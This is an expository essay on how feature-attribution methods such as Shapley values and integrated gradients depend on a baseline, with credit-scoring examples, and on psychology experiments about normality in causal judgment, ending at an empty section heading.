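# Attribution baselines as standards of normality

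## How feature attributions depend on a comparison case

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. A model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. A lender's model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record and returns a credit score. An attribution method then gives each feature a number, called its attribution, as its share of that output. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Lenders can use attributions when they decline an applicant, because US law requires them to send an adverse action notice that gives the reasons for the decision or tells the applicant of the right to obtain them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, list these notices among the signs of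 a growing demand for explanations of models.

Most attribution methods measure how much each feature raises or lowers an output relative to some other value, so they need a second input, called the baseline, to compare the case with. The baseline can be a list of zeros, an average applicant, a sample of the whole population, or a group such as approved applicants or people of the applicant's own age or sex. People also explain events by comparison, often with what normally happens, and *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) connects the two practices. This connection suggests a stronger claim, that the baseline has the same role in an attribution as a normal case has when people pick out causes. On this view, an explanation names the features that differ from the baseline and leaves out those that match it. How far the claim holds depends partly on psychology and partly on the arithmetic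 of the methods, which is easier to examine first.

### Why an attribution needs a baseline

A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an obvious attribution for a feature is its weight times its value, which is what it contributes to the sum. Chen and colleagues point out that even this attribution depends on an implicit comparison with an input in which the feature equals zero.

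More complex models have no single weight for each feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. A gradient needs no baseline, but it makes a poor attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why with a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that used only the gradient would give the feature no share in the output, even though nothing else could have raised the output from 0 to 1. To account for that rise, the method has to compare the output at 2 with the output at some lower value, which is the baseline.

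Attributions also depend on a comparison case because a removed feature usually has to be replaced with something. Removing a feature is a natural way to measure what it does, but a model that expects four numbers will not usually run on three. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. One of them is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around the case being explained. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), LIME gives an absent word in a text a count of zero and replaces an absent patch of an image with an average of the neighbouring pixels. These values serve as baselines, though LIME's users may never think of them that way.

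Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every method whose attributions add up to a total needs a reference point of this sort, explicit or implicit. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) sort methods by where their baseline comes from. Gradients, which they class as measures of sensitivity, have no baseline. Some attribution methods, such as the product of gradient and input value, have a baseline fixed by the method itself. Others, including the two described in the rest of this section, take one from the user. To see whether these differences matter, Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. Since the equations are known, they could work out from the physics what each type of explanation should look like. They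 found that the types of method answer different questions, rather than approximating one true explanation more or less well.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is a weighted average of the change in profit when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. In attribution, the features correspond to the employees, the model's output to the profit, and a feature at its baseline value to an employee who stays at home.

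Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the case, $b$ for the baseline and $N$ for the set of all $n$ features. For any subset $S$ of the features, one can build a hybrid input, which takes the features in $S$ from the case and the rest from the baseline. The payoff of $S$ is the amount by which the output for this hybrid input differs from the output for the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{N \setminus S}) - f(b)$$

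Here $x_S$ stands for the case's values on the features in $S$, and $b_{N \setminus S}$ for the baseline's values on all the others. Merrick and Taly call a game with this payoff a single-reference game, because one input, $b$, fills every gap. The attribution of feature $i$ is then its Shapley value in the game:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

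The sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty one. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to its value in the case, after the features in $S$ have switched. In the fraction, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so $4!$ is $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

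A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features are switched from their baseline values to the case's values one at a time, with the average taken over every possible order. With four features, there are 24 orders and 16 combinations of baseline and case values, including the baseline and the case themselves. With twenty features, there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample.

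Much of the method's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule under which a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole payoff, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. But the theorem takes the payoff $v$ as given, and in attribution the definition of $v$ includes the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several methods that all compute Shapley values and are all defended by appeal to the theorem, but give very different attributions because they fill in absent features differently. The paper concludes that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any one of the methods.

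### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves from the baseline to the case in a straight line, with all features changing together, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the case at $\alpha = 1$. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient for feature $i$ at that position, and the integral averages these gradients over the whole line. The factor in front, $x_i - b_i$, is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the case. In the one-feature example above, with a baseline of 0 and a case at 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is one half and the feature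 changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Both methods have the property of completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ by either method. For Shapley values the reason is plain from the recipe. In any one order the changes lead step by step from $f(b)$ to $f(x)$, so they add up to the difference, and an average over orders has the same total. For integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method (2023)* credits completeness with giving the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In a credit score, completeness makes an attribution of −20 readable as 20 points of the gap between this applicant and the baseline.

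Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the total being divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. The attributions then add up to roughly the output itself, and readers can ignore the baseline. Merrick and Taly instead allow any input to serve as the baseline and ask readers to interpret the attributions relative to it.

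In both formulas, a feature with the same value in the case and the baseline gets an attribution of zero. In the Shapley formula, switching the feature from its baseline value to its case value doesn't change the model's output, and in integrated gradients the factor $x_i - b_i$ is zero. A feature that differs from the baseline can also get zero, for example because the model doesn't use it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree where features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0,0) and a case of (1,3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to case, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2, since neither alone can raise the minimum above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.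 Sundararajan and Najmi use $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with the same baseline and a case of (5,1). Integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the features' values, and Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi also explain that if each feature's change from baseline to case is split into many small steps, and each step is treated as a separate player, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps shrink, provided the function is smooth.

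Integrated gradients needs a model with useful gradients, which tree-based models lack because their output changes in jumps. Shapley values work for any model, but their hybrid inputs may combine values that never occur together, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the attributions. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo fitted neural networks to simulated data with and without interactions, and found differences between the two methods that they did not consider excessive. They recommended Shapley values with a baseline as more widely applicable, because tree-based models are so common. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for each method, and both theorems take the baseline as given.

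### One output, two baselines

A small example from Sarpong and Commey isolates the effect of the baseline. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, so its output for the case (1,1) is 1. The example compares the baselines (0,0) and (1,0). For each baseline, the Shapley calculation uses the model's output for four inputs.

| Features from the case | Output with baseline (0,0) | Output with baseline (1,0) |
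|---|---|---|
| None | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Only the first | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Only the second | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Both | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Two features can be switched in two orders. Under the baseline (0,0), the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature is switched last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. Under the baseline (1,0), the first feature already has its value of 1, so switching it never changes the output. The second feature raises the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so the attributions are 0 and 1.

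Integrated gradients gives the same numbers. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal $\alpha$, and the gradient for each feature is the value of the other. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, and each feature changes by 1, so each gets 1/2. On the line from (1,0) to (1,1), the first feature does not change and gets 0. The gradient for the second is the value of the first, which is always 1, so the second gets 1. Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree on a plain product of features.

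Both calculations use the same model, case and output, and their totals are equal because each baseline has an output of 0. But the contrastive question ("why this rather than that?") is different. Reaching an output of 1 requires both features when the baseline has both at zero, and only the second when the baseline already has the first. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their baselines, and nothing in the function $x_1x_2$ favours either.

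### Many baselines at once

Often a user has no single input in mind for the comparison. Instead of one baseline the user can then supply a reference distribution $D$: many inputs, each with a weight. The payoff of a subset $S$ becomes an average over these inputs,

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, R_{N \setminus S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(R)\bigr]$$

where $R$ is an input that one draws at random from $D$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the weighted average over all such draws. In words: put the case's values for the features in $S$ into every reference input in turn, average the outputs, and subtract the average output of the untouched reference inputs.

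Proposition 1 of Merrick and Taly reduces this game to simpler ones. If $v_R$ is the single-reference game in which the input $R$ serves as the baseline, then

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(v_R)\bigr]$$

The attributions against a reference distribution are the weighted average of the attributions against each of its members. By definition, $v_D(S)$ is the weighted average of $v_R(S)$ over the references $R$ in $D$, for every subset $S$. The Shapley formula is linear in the payoffs, so averaging the payoffs first gives the same result as averaging the attributions afterwards.

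For the product of two features, averaging the attributions from single-reference games gives the same result as computing attributions from the averaged payoffs. Let the case be (1,1) and the reference distribution consist of (0,0) and (1,0) with equal weights. The two single-reference games give attributions of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), which average to (1/4, 3/4). The averaged payoff is 0 when neither feature or only the first comes from the case, 1/2 when only the second does, and 1 when both do. The first feature therefore adds 0 in one order and 1/2 in the other, an average of 1/4, and the second adds 1 and 1/2, an average of 3/4. The attributions sum to the output for the case minus the average output over the reference distribution, which is an adapted form of completeness.

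Merrick and Taly conclude that several existing methods that look different are averages over the same family of single-reference games, and differ only in the weight they give to each reference input. Because each attribution is an average, a user who samples reference inputs can put a standard confidence interval on it. But a feature that gets +10 against half of the reference inputs and −10 against the other half averages 0, as if it had no influence, so Merrick and Taly advise looking at the spread before trusting the mean. The averaging result does not extend to a conditional baseline, which draws the missing features from cases that share the features already in place, because its reference inputs change with $S$.

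Expected Gradients is a version of the procedure for integrated gradients. *FRInGe (2026)* describes it as averaging integrated gradients over baselines from a reference distribution, typically the data on hand.

### A declined applicant and a linear score

A hypothetical lender scores applicants by a fixed rule. Each applicant starts with 600 points. The lender adds one point for every thousand dollars of yearly income and 3 points for each year of credit history. It subtracts 30 points for each late payment and one point for every percentage point of card utilisation, the share of the applicant's credit card limit that is in use. It approves anyone who scores 620 or more.

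An applicant has an income of 40 thousand dollars, a card utilisation of 60 percent, one late payment and five years of credit history. The score is

$$600 + 40 - 60 - 30 + 15 = 565$$

which is 55 points below the cutoff, and the lender declines the application.

For a rule of this kind every attribution has a simple form. Write $w_i$ for the weight of feature $i$: 1 for income, −1 for utilisation, −30 for late payments and 3 for years of history. When feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, its own term in the sum changes by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ and the other terms stay where they were. The order of the switches makes no difference, so the Shapley value is

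$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

For integrated gradients, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere on the line, so its average is also $w_i$. Multiplying this average by the difference $x_i - b_i$ gives the same expression. The starting value of 600 cancels out because the applicant and the baseline share it.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this form to compute integrated gradients for a linear model. Feng and colleagues show that the two methods also agree for every smooth model that is a sum of functions of single features. Lundberg and Lee state the Shapley version with each feature's average as $b_i$, assuming that the features are independent. They also give the model's constant term, here 600, as the output from which the attributions start. This is correct only if the feature averages, each multiplied by its weight,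 sum to zero. In general, the attributions start from the average output.

By Proposition 1, a reference distribution is as easy to handle as a single reference input. The average of $w_i(x_i - R_i)$ over many reference inputs $R$ is $w_i$ times the difference between the applicant's value and the average reference value. In a linear model, a thousand reference applicants therefore give the same attributions as one applicant with their average income, utilisation, number of late payments and length of history. This shortcut doesn't work for models with interactions.

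| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 40 | 40 − baseline income |
| Card utilisation (percent) | −1 | 60 | baseline utilisation − 60 |
| Late payments | −30 | 1 | 30 × (baseline late payments − 1) |
| Credit history (years) | 3 | 5 | 3 × (5 − baseline years) |

By completeness, the four attributions sum to 565 minus the baseline's score, and a negative attribution counts against the applicant. The sign of each attribution depends on the baseline. For example, utilisation of 60 percent counts against the applicant if the baseline's utilisation is lower, counts in the applicant's favour if it is higher, and gets an attribution of zero if the two are equal. A lender that took its reasons from these numbers would give the feature with the most negative attribution as its leading reason. The weights and the applicant's values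 are the same in every explanation, so the leading reason depends only on the baseline.

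## What counts as normal when people pick out a cause

A lender that names a leading reason picks one feature out of several that lowered the score. People do much the same when they explain ordinary events. A dropped match starts a forest fire that could not have burned without oxygen, yet people name the match as the cause, not the oxygen. Researchers call naming one or a few of an event's many causes causal selection, and their work on it led to the idea that a baseline represents a normal case. They use "normal" both for what usually happens and for what ought to happen. Their experiments suggest that people combine the two, and that people sometimes judge an abnormal event to be less of a cause than a normal one.

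### Abnormal conditions and their alternatives

Many philosophers have treated causal selection as a distraction. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that nobody has the right to call any one of them the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took causal selection more seriously in *Causation in the Law* (1959), proposing that people treat conditions that are normal for the situation, such as oxygen in the air, as background, and abnormal ones, such as a lit match on the forest floor, as causes. A condition that is background in one situation can therefore count as a cause in another. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, imagine a place where people strike matches all the time and a fire starts only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. People there should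 be more willing to say that the oxygen caused the fire.

In 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published norm theory, which describes where the standard of normality comes from. On their account, people judge an event against a standard that it brings to mind after it happens, rather than an expectation they formed beforehand. The standard is made up of similar cases from memory and imagined alternatives. An event seems abnormal when people can easily think of alternatives that differ from it. Merrick and Taly appeal to this theory when they connect Shapley values with human explanation.

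An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009), shows how people choose the alternatives. Participants read that a Mr Jones died in a road accident on his way home from work. In one version he had left early to run errands, and in another he had left at the usual time but taken a scenic route. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only" on behalf of his family. Those who read that he left early mostly wished he had left at his regular time, and those who read about the scenic route wished he had taken his regular one. Either change would have saved him in either version, but people changed whatever was unusual.

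Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski's abnormal conditions account, also from 1986, turned Hart and Honoré's proposal into a psychological theory. On this account, people look for a necessary condition that is abnormal compared with a contrasting case, which they draw from their knowledge of other cases. If a student fails an exam that nearly everyone else passed, people see something about the student as the cause, but if nearly everyone failed, they see the exam as the cause. The question "why did this student fail?" is therefore contrastive even though it mentions no alternative.

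Hitchcock and Knobe combine these ideas into a sequence of steps. People rate events from normal to abnormal. When something abnormal happens, they think about what would have followed if something more normal had happened instead. If the outcome would have been quite different, they judge the abnormal event to be a cause. When something normal happens, they may never think about its absence, so they don't call it a cause even if the outcome depended on it. Normality is also partly relative, so a fairly unusual event can escape notice if another event in the same story is more unusual.

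### Common, permitted and working as designed

Something is statistically normal if it is common or typical, and prescriptively normal if it meets a rule, standard or ideal. A sunny winter in Oregon is statistically abnormal but breaks no rule. If a police force usually denied suspects their rights, doing so would be statistically normal for that force but prescriptively abnormal.

*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) contains the best-known test of the prescriptive sense. In its story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them, despite the receptionist's reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

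Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 5.2, and the statement that the assistant caused it averaged 2.8. Both had done the same thing, and both acts were common, so statistical normality can't explain the difference.

Professors and assistants differ in more than their right to take pens, but later experiments kept the same roles and changed the rule. Icard and colleagues report that when everyone was allowed to take pens, participants were significantly less inclined to blame the shortage on the professor's act. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not, so the rule outweighed how often each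 group took pens.

Rules that aren't moral can also have this effect. In a questionnaire study with 3,422 participants, Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The machine is designed so that the black wire touches the battery and the red wire does not. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. The red wire has broken what Hitchcock and Knobe call a norm of proper functioning. Participants gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit, and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. The 327 professional philosophers among them showed the same pattern.

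*Absence and Abnormality* adds local customs to the list, with the example of a man who shocks people by not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue. The same fact can be normal in one category and abnormal in another. Suppose a typical applicant to the invented lender uses 60 percent of the card limit, but the lender regards 10 percent as right. The declined applicant's 60 percent utilisation is then statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal, and whether it stands out depends on which standard the reader has in mind.

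Hitchcock and Knobe argue that rules affect judgments about causes because people single out a cause in order to find a good place to intervene. Stopping either the professors or the assistants from taking pens would solve the receptionist's problem, but stopping the assistants would inconvenience people who had done nothing wrong. Frequencies matter because an intervention should also work in future cases. Suppose a referee rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could give up the word or look for a more ordinary referee, and the second plan will help with later papers because few referees care about "and". In machines and organisations, the safest repair is usually to restore the designed arrangement, because the other parts rely on it.

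### Between the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, found signs that people judge what is normal by a single standard that draws on both the average and the ideal. If people used two separate standards, a researcher would have to find out which one they applied in each judgment. The study asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television a day or servings of vegetables a month. About a third estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal.

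| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.67 | 3.52 | 7.30 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

For television, drinks and exercise, the normal amount lies between the average and the ideal. The same was true of 14 of the 20 quantities, where chance would give about a third. The doctor's lateness is one of the exceptions, since the delay people called normal was slightly longer than their estimate of the average and far from their ideal. Over all 20 quantities, the average predicted what people called normal better than the ideal did, but adding the ideal improved the prediction.

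Bear and Knobe's earlier comparisons were between groups, on quantities they chose because they expected the average and the ideal to differ. A later experiment in the same paper controlled both. Its 302 participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", each graded from A to F for how well it worked. Bear and Knobe varied the average length of the tools and, separately, the length that earned an A. Some participants then adjusted a picture until it showed a normal stagnar, and others until it showed an average one. Both the average length and the best length influenced the length people chose for a normal stagnar. The best length did not shift the "average" answers towards it, so the effect was not simply a mistake about the average. Forty-seven percent of the "normal" answers fell between the two lengths, compared with the third expected by chance.

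How much the ideal matters also depends on the question. Bear and Knobe asked how large or small various amounts were and calculated the point at which "small" turned into "large". That point was very close to the average. For television it was 3.83 hours a day, compared with an average of 4.00 and a normal amount of 3.03. These results do not give a fixed formula for combining the average with the ideal, but they do count against treating the average as the normal case without further argument. Scientists often compare data with the mean, and Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, treat this practice as itself needing explanation.

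### How one cause affects another

When an outcome has two possible causes, normality affects people's causal judgments in three ways. In abnormal inflation, both causes are needed and people judge the more abnormal one to be more of a cause, as with the professor's pen. In supersession, both causes are needed and people judge one to be less of a cause because the other is abnormal. In abnormal deflation, either cause would have been enough, and people judge the more abnormal one to be less of a cause.

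Icard and colleagues illustrate supersession with a 2015 experiment by Kominsky and colleagues. A player named Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. He gets heads and rolls a 12. In one version he needed more than 2, which was almost certain, and in the other more than 11, which was very unlikely. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin flip when he had needed the unlikely roll, although the coin had the same odds and played the same part in both versions. When either the coin or the dice was enough to win, the normality of the roll made no such difference to judgments about the coin.

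Abnormal deflation was a prediction before it was a finding. It came out of a formula that Icard and colleagues devised to explain the patterns already known. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining variations on what happened, and that they imagine normal variations more often than abnormal ones. For a cause $C$ and an effect $E$ that both occurred, the causal strength of $C$ is

$$\kappa(C,E) = P(C{=}0)\cdot \mathrm{nec}(C) + P(C{=}1)\cdot \mathrm{suf}(C)$$

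Here $P(C{=}1)$ is the probability that someone who imagines the situation imagines it with the cause present, and $P(C{=}0) = 1 - P(C{=}1)$ is the probability that they imagine it without the cause. In the simplest reading, $P(C{=}1)$ is how often $C$ happens. Icard and colleagues also let it rise with prescriptive normality, so that people imagine a professor who obeys the rules more readily than one who breaks them.

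The term $\mathrm{nec}(C)$ measures whether $C$ was necessary in the actual circumstances. It is 1 if the effect disappears when $C$ is removed and the other cause is left as it was, which happens when both causes were needed. It is 0 if the effect still occurs because the other cause was enough.

The term $\mathrm{suf}(C)$ measures sufficiency when circumstances vary. Put $C$ in place, let the other cause, $A$, be present or absent according to its own normality, and ask how often the effect occurs. If either cause is enough, the effect always occurs and $\mathrm{suf}(C)$ is 1. If both are needed, it occurs only when $A$ is present, and $\mathrm{suf}(C)$ equals $P(A)$, the probability of imagining $A$ as present. Writing $P(C)$ for $P(C{=}1)$, the formula becomes

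$$\kappa = 1 - P(C)\,[1 - P(A)] \quad\text{if both are needed,}\qquad \kappa = P(C) \quad\text{if either is enough.}$$

In the following illustration, a normal cause has a probability of 0.8 and an abnormal one a probability of 0.1.

| The cause | The other cause | Strength if both are needed | Strength if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 0.98 | 0.10 |
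| Normal | Abnormal | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 0.91 | 0.10 |

When the outcome requires both causes and the other cause is normal, making one cause abnormal raises its strength from 0.84 to 0.98 (abnormal inflation). Making the other cause abnormal instead lowers that strength to 0.28 (supersession). When either cause is enough, the formula does not include the other cause's normality, which matches the result for the coin and dice. In this case, making a cause abnormal lowers its own strength from 0.80 to 0.10 (abnormal deflation).

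A more obvious measure of causal strength is how far the cause raises the probability of the effect. When both causes are needed, that measure equals $[1-P(C)]\,P(A)$, so it yields both abnormal inflation and supersession. But when either cause is enough, it equals $[1-P(C)]\,[1-P(A)]$, so an abnormal cause is again stronger. Icard and colleagues found no existing measure that fitted more than two of the three effects known at the time, and none of the measures they compared in detail predicted abnormal deflation.

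### Testing the prediction

Icard and colleagues tested abnormal deflation in two online experiments with 480 participants each. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off only if two people are present, and in others one person is enough. Suzy always follows the rules, but in some versions Billy breaks them by being there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the detector to go off. Three other stories had the same design, and each participant read one version of one story. The second experiment replaced the broken rules with unlikely events. Excluding people who had misunderstood their story left 426 ratings in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

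| Experiment | Structure | Rating when normal | Rating when abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Broken rules | Either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Unlikely events | Both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Unlikely events | Either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Abnormality raised the ratings when both causes were needed and lowered them when either was enough, for both rules and frequencies. All four differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the rise of 2.24 points was more than twice the fall of 0.93.

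The formula predicts the direction of these changes better than it predicts the ratings themselves. If Billy and Suzy are equally normal, with a probability of $p$ each, the formula gives $1 - p + p^2$ when both are needed and $p$ when either is enough. The difference is $(1-p)^2$, which is never negative, so a rule-abiding Billy should get at least as high a rating when both are needed. In the first experiment his rating was lower, at 3.37 when both were needed and 4.18 when either was enough. Icard and colleagues offer the formula mainly as an account of how judgments change with normality, and leave larger networks of causes and quantities with more than two values to later work. They also point out that their experiments did not directly test whether people imagine alternatives as the formula assumes.

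The formula makes more specific predictions that its designers had not yet tested. In the illustration above, abnormal inflation adds 0.14 to a cause's strength when the other cause is normal and 0.63 when it is abnormal. Supersession subtracts 0.56 from a normal cause and only 0.07 from an abnormal one. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, tested both predictions with 1,008 participants and found support for each. This is stronger evidence than another demonstration of abnormal inflation would be, because many theories predict inflation but few predict how its size depends on the other cause. Knobe and Icard also worked on the new experiment, so it isn't an independent check.

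A lending rule can have either structure. Suppose a second lender turns down anyone who has a late payment or uses more than half of the card limit. The applicant from the first section, with one late payment and a utilisation of 60 percent, fails both tests. If late payments are rare among applicants and high utilisation is common, the formula gives the late payment a lower causal strength than the high utilisation (0.10 against 0.80 with the probabilities used above). If the lender instead turns down only people who fail both tests, the late payment gets 0.98 and the high utilisation 0.28. The applicant and the rarity of late payments are the same in both cases, so the change in scores comes from the rule.

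### Other explanations of the effect

Some researchers attribute these effects to something other than the way people imagine alternatives. They think that participants hear the word "caused" as a question about responsibility, or that the rules of polite conversation or a dislike of the rule-breaker shape the answers. All of these accounts predict the same result for the pen story. Abnormal deflation is harder for the rival accounts to explain, because the person who broke the rule gets the lower rating. The statistical version of the experiment is also hard for them to explain, since nobody in it has done anything wrong.

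Icard and colleagues accept that several processes may operate together. Abnormal inflation was smaller in their story about starting a car, which had a good outcome, than in the stories that ended badly. They suggest that participants may have been reluctant to credit a good outcome to someone who had behaved badly. Other critics they cite would explain the effects of rules and frequencies separately, which would mean giving up the single scale of normality.

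*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) describes a rival view of what causal selection is for, in which people look for relationships that hold in other circumstances and so help with prediction and control. If this view is right, people should prefer causes that keep working when background conditions change, and normality should not have a strong influence. The experiments with pens, wires and motion detectors fit Hitchcock and Knobe's account of intervention better. Still, the sufficiency term in the formula of Icard and colleagues is also higher for causes that work in many circumstances, and normality affects that term only by determining which circumstances to try.

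## The argument that a baseline is a standard of normality

People who pick out a cause compare what happened with what normally happens, and an attribution method compares a case with a baseline. This likeness supports an argument that a baseline has the role of a normal case:

1. An attribution explains the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.
2. When there is a single baseline, a feature whose value in the case equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero.
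3. When people pick out causes, they pass over factors that match the normal case.
4. So the baseline has the same role in an attribution as the normal case has in a causal judgment.

Merrick and Taly do not set out the argument in these steps, but the steps make explicit the connection they draw between Shapley values and human explanation. The first two premises are mathematical. The third is a generalisation from experiments, and it has an exception in abnormal deflation, where people judge the more normal of two causes to be more of a cause. The conclusion rests on an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of comparison are.

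### Features that match the baseline

Premise 1 restates completeness, which is a weaker claim than it may seem. Suppose the baseline for the declined applicant is someone with the same income, card utilisation and credit history but no late payments. The baseline scores 595 and the applicant 565, so the attributions sum to −30, all of it assigned to the late payment. This explains why the applicant scored 30 points below the baseline, but it doesn't explain why the lender declined the application, because the lender would decline the baseline applicant too.

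Premise 2 has a short proof for Shapley values. Suppose that feature $i$ has the same value in the case and the baseline, and let $S$ be any subset of the other features. The hybrid input for $S$ takes feature $i$ from the baseline, and the hybrid input for $S \cup \{i\}$ takes it from the case. The two inputs agree on every other feature, and they agree on feature $i$ because $x_i = b_i$. They are therefore the same input, and the model returns the same output for both:

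$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = 0 \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is zero. The proof holds for any model, whatever interactions it contains.

Integrated gradients gives a feature zero attribution when the applicant's value equals the baseline, because the factor $x_i - b_i$ is then zero. This holds even if the model is very sensitive to the feature near that value.

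With a reference distribution, matching becomes a matter of degree. The attribution is then an average over the reference inputs, and each input that shares the case's value on feature $i$ adds zero to that average. If a share $m$ of the reference inputs matches the case on feature $i$, then

$$\phi_i(v_D) = (1-m)\times \bigl(\text{average of } \phi_i(v_R) \text{ over the references that do not match}\bigr)$$

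Suppose that 95 of 100 reference applicants have one late payment, like the declined applicant, and the other five have none. The late payment's attribution is then 0.05 × (−30) = −1.5 points, compared with −30 if none of the reference applicants had paid late. The more common a value is among the reference applicants, the closer its attribution is to zero. This is the closest the arithmetic comes to the idea that ordinary conditions belong to the background.

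Higgs and colleagues saw the effect of matching in their weather-like system. They explained their network's forecasts against two baselines: the system's average state, and a single state at the edge of the region the system moves in. The network and the method stayed the same, but the apparent importance of the variables changed. They warn that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the chosen baseline.

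### Normal outcomes and normal features

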